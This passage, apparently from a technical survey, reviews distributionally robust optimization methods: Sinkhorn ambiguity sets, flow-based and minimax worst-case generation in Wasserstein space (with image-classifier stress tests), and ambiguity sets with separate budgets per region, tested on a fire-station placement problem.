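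Feng and Li give what they describe as the first finite-sample probabilistic guarantee for a Sinkhorn set. Even with this guarantee, the set can't contain a distribution that ν rules out. They estimate the state of a system from noisy measurements, while Cescon and colleagues plan the path of a Boeing 747 through turbulence. Both find that the robust problem becomes a convex program.

For stress tests, the modeller also needs the worst-case distribution itself, which the usual dual methods give only indirectly. *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, 2025) proposes algorithms that return both the robust decision and samples from this distribution.

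### Learning a map to the worst case

In *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) consider Sinkhorn methods better suited to low-dimensional problems. They want a continuous worst case because finding a discrete one can require a linear program with about N² variables, and because the result does not extend to inputs outside the training set.

Their method, FlowDRO, assumes that the data come from a distribution P with a density. A theorem of Brenier's then implies that the adversary loses nothing by using a map T that sends each input to a single destination. With an order-2 distance and a fixed penalty λ in place of a radius, the adversary solves

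$$\max_T\;\mathbb E_{x\sim P}\big[\ell(T(x))-\lambda\|T(x)-x\|^2\big]$$

FlowDRO represents the map T with a neural network made of blocks. It trains the blocks one after another, and each block moves the samples a little further. The trained map also applies to new inputs.

Xu and colleagues attacked a VGG-16 image classifier on CIFAR-10, using the same total squared change to the images for every attack. FlowDRO lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 24.2%, while two pointwise attacks, both versions of projected gradient descent, lowered it to 61.4% and 41.6%. This comparison probably overstates FlowDRO's advantage. The one network that Le and colleagues reported without adversarial training fell to 0% accuracy under every attack they tabulated, so either Xu and colleagues' changes to the images were very small or their pointwise attacks were weak.

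FlowDRO tended to push handwritten digits at the edge of their own cluster into a neighbouring one, since these moves were the shortest. This fits the knapsack account of the zero-one loss.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, train the classifier and the map together. For each batch of examples, the algorithm does the following:

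1. Move each altered example a small step in the direction that most increases its loss minus the transport penalty.
2. Update the classifier to lower its loss on the altered examples.
3. Train a separate network to predict each altered example from the original.

On a regression with 200 two-dimensional examples, this reached the same solution as a method that fully solves the adversary's problem before each model update, using 751 gradient evaluations instead of 1,078.

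Cheng and colleagues prove convergence to a stationary point under several sets of assumptions. One set requires a smooth loss, a single best destination for each input, and a gradient that is large wherever the adversary is far from the maximum. Under these assumptions the best map is continuous. The true worst-case map for the zero-one loss is not continuous, because the adversary moves inputs just inside the cut-off distance and leaves those just outside it in place. The theory also assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't show how accurate the learned map is on new inputs.

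For images, both groups ran the adversary on the codes of an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it. Cheng and colleagues used 32 numbers per image and 1,000 training images for handwritten digits, and 256 numbers and 2,000 training images for CIFAR-10. They applied the learned maps to test images, judged the results by eye, and described them as semantically meaningful deformations. For the digits, they displayed the test images whose pixels had changed most. They did not measure how realistic the images were or how close they came to the worst case.

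Much of the realism probably comes from the autoencoder, since its output tends to resemble the images it was trained on. This also restricts the adversary in a way the radius doesn't reflect. If the autoencoder reproduces a rare kind of image badly, the adversary may be unable to generate it. Any robustness guarantee also applies to distances between codes, not between images.

A realistic image can also have the wrong label. The digits in both papers change towards other classes, and Xu and colleagues show a 0 that becomes an 8. The attack keeps the original label, so a classifier that correctly reads the new digit as an 8 incurs a high loss. Training on such examples would teach it that some 8s are 0s. The change is useful in Xu and colleagues' privacy application, which aims to disguise the original image, but in a stress test of a classifier the result is a mislabelled example.

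### A separate budget for each region

Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, return to the shared budget, which lets the adversary spend everything in one part of the data. They divide the space into regions A₁, …, A_m and give each its own budget b_k. A distribution belongs to the set if some transport plan π from the data satisfies

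$$\mathbb E_\pi\big[\mathbb 1\{z\in A_k\}\,d(z,z')^p\big]\le b_k\qquad\text{for every region } k$$

Each region's budget applies to the probability mass that starts there, and that mass may move anywhere. The dual has one multiplier λ_k for each region instead of a single λ, and Papagoudis and Boskos prove that this dual is exact under mild conditions.

In the earlier calculation with ten examples at distances of 0.1 to 1.0 from the decision boundary, the order-1 adversary used a budget of 0.06 to flip the nearest three. Suppose those three form one region, the other seven form another, and each region gets a budget of 0.03. The adversary can now flip only two of the first three. With the other 0.03, it flips 75% of the weight of the example at 0.4. The overall error falls only from 30% to 27.5%, but the error in the first region falls from 100% to 67%. Local budgets therefore matter most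 when the modeller cares about one region, as in a fairness audit of a small group.

Papagoudis and Boskos tested the sets on the placement of two fire stations, each responsible for part of a long, narrow city divided into three regions. To set the budgets, they simulated many samples from a family of possible incident distributions and chose values for which each kind of set contained the true distribution at least 70% of the time. This gave a radius of 0.319 for the order-1 Wasserstein ball and regional budgets of 0.100, 0.195 and 0.109. The regional budgets add up to 0.404, more than the ball's radius, so the new set doesn't lie entirely inside the ball. But in each of the two outer regions, the adversary can use only about a third of the budget the ball would allow.

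In 100 trials with 100 samples each, the local budgets gave a lower true expected cost than the ball 93 times for one station and 68 times for the other. These counts don't show how much lower the cost was. The true distribution also belonged to the family used for calibration, which a real planner couldn't rely on.

There is no finite-sample formula yet for choosing the regional budgets, which Papagoudis and Boskos leave to future work, and the 70% coverage applies only to the simulated family. They divide the budget because, with many samples from a uniform distribution, sampling error is spread almost evenly over the space, but real shifts are often uneven. If a new housing estate changes the pattern of fires in a single district, the transport needed there may exceed the local budget even though the city-wide total is small. An ordinary ball with the same total budget would contain that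 shift, but the set with local budgets would exclude it, so its worst-case cost would no longer be an upper bound on the true cost.
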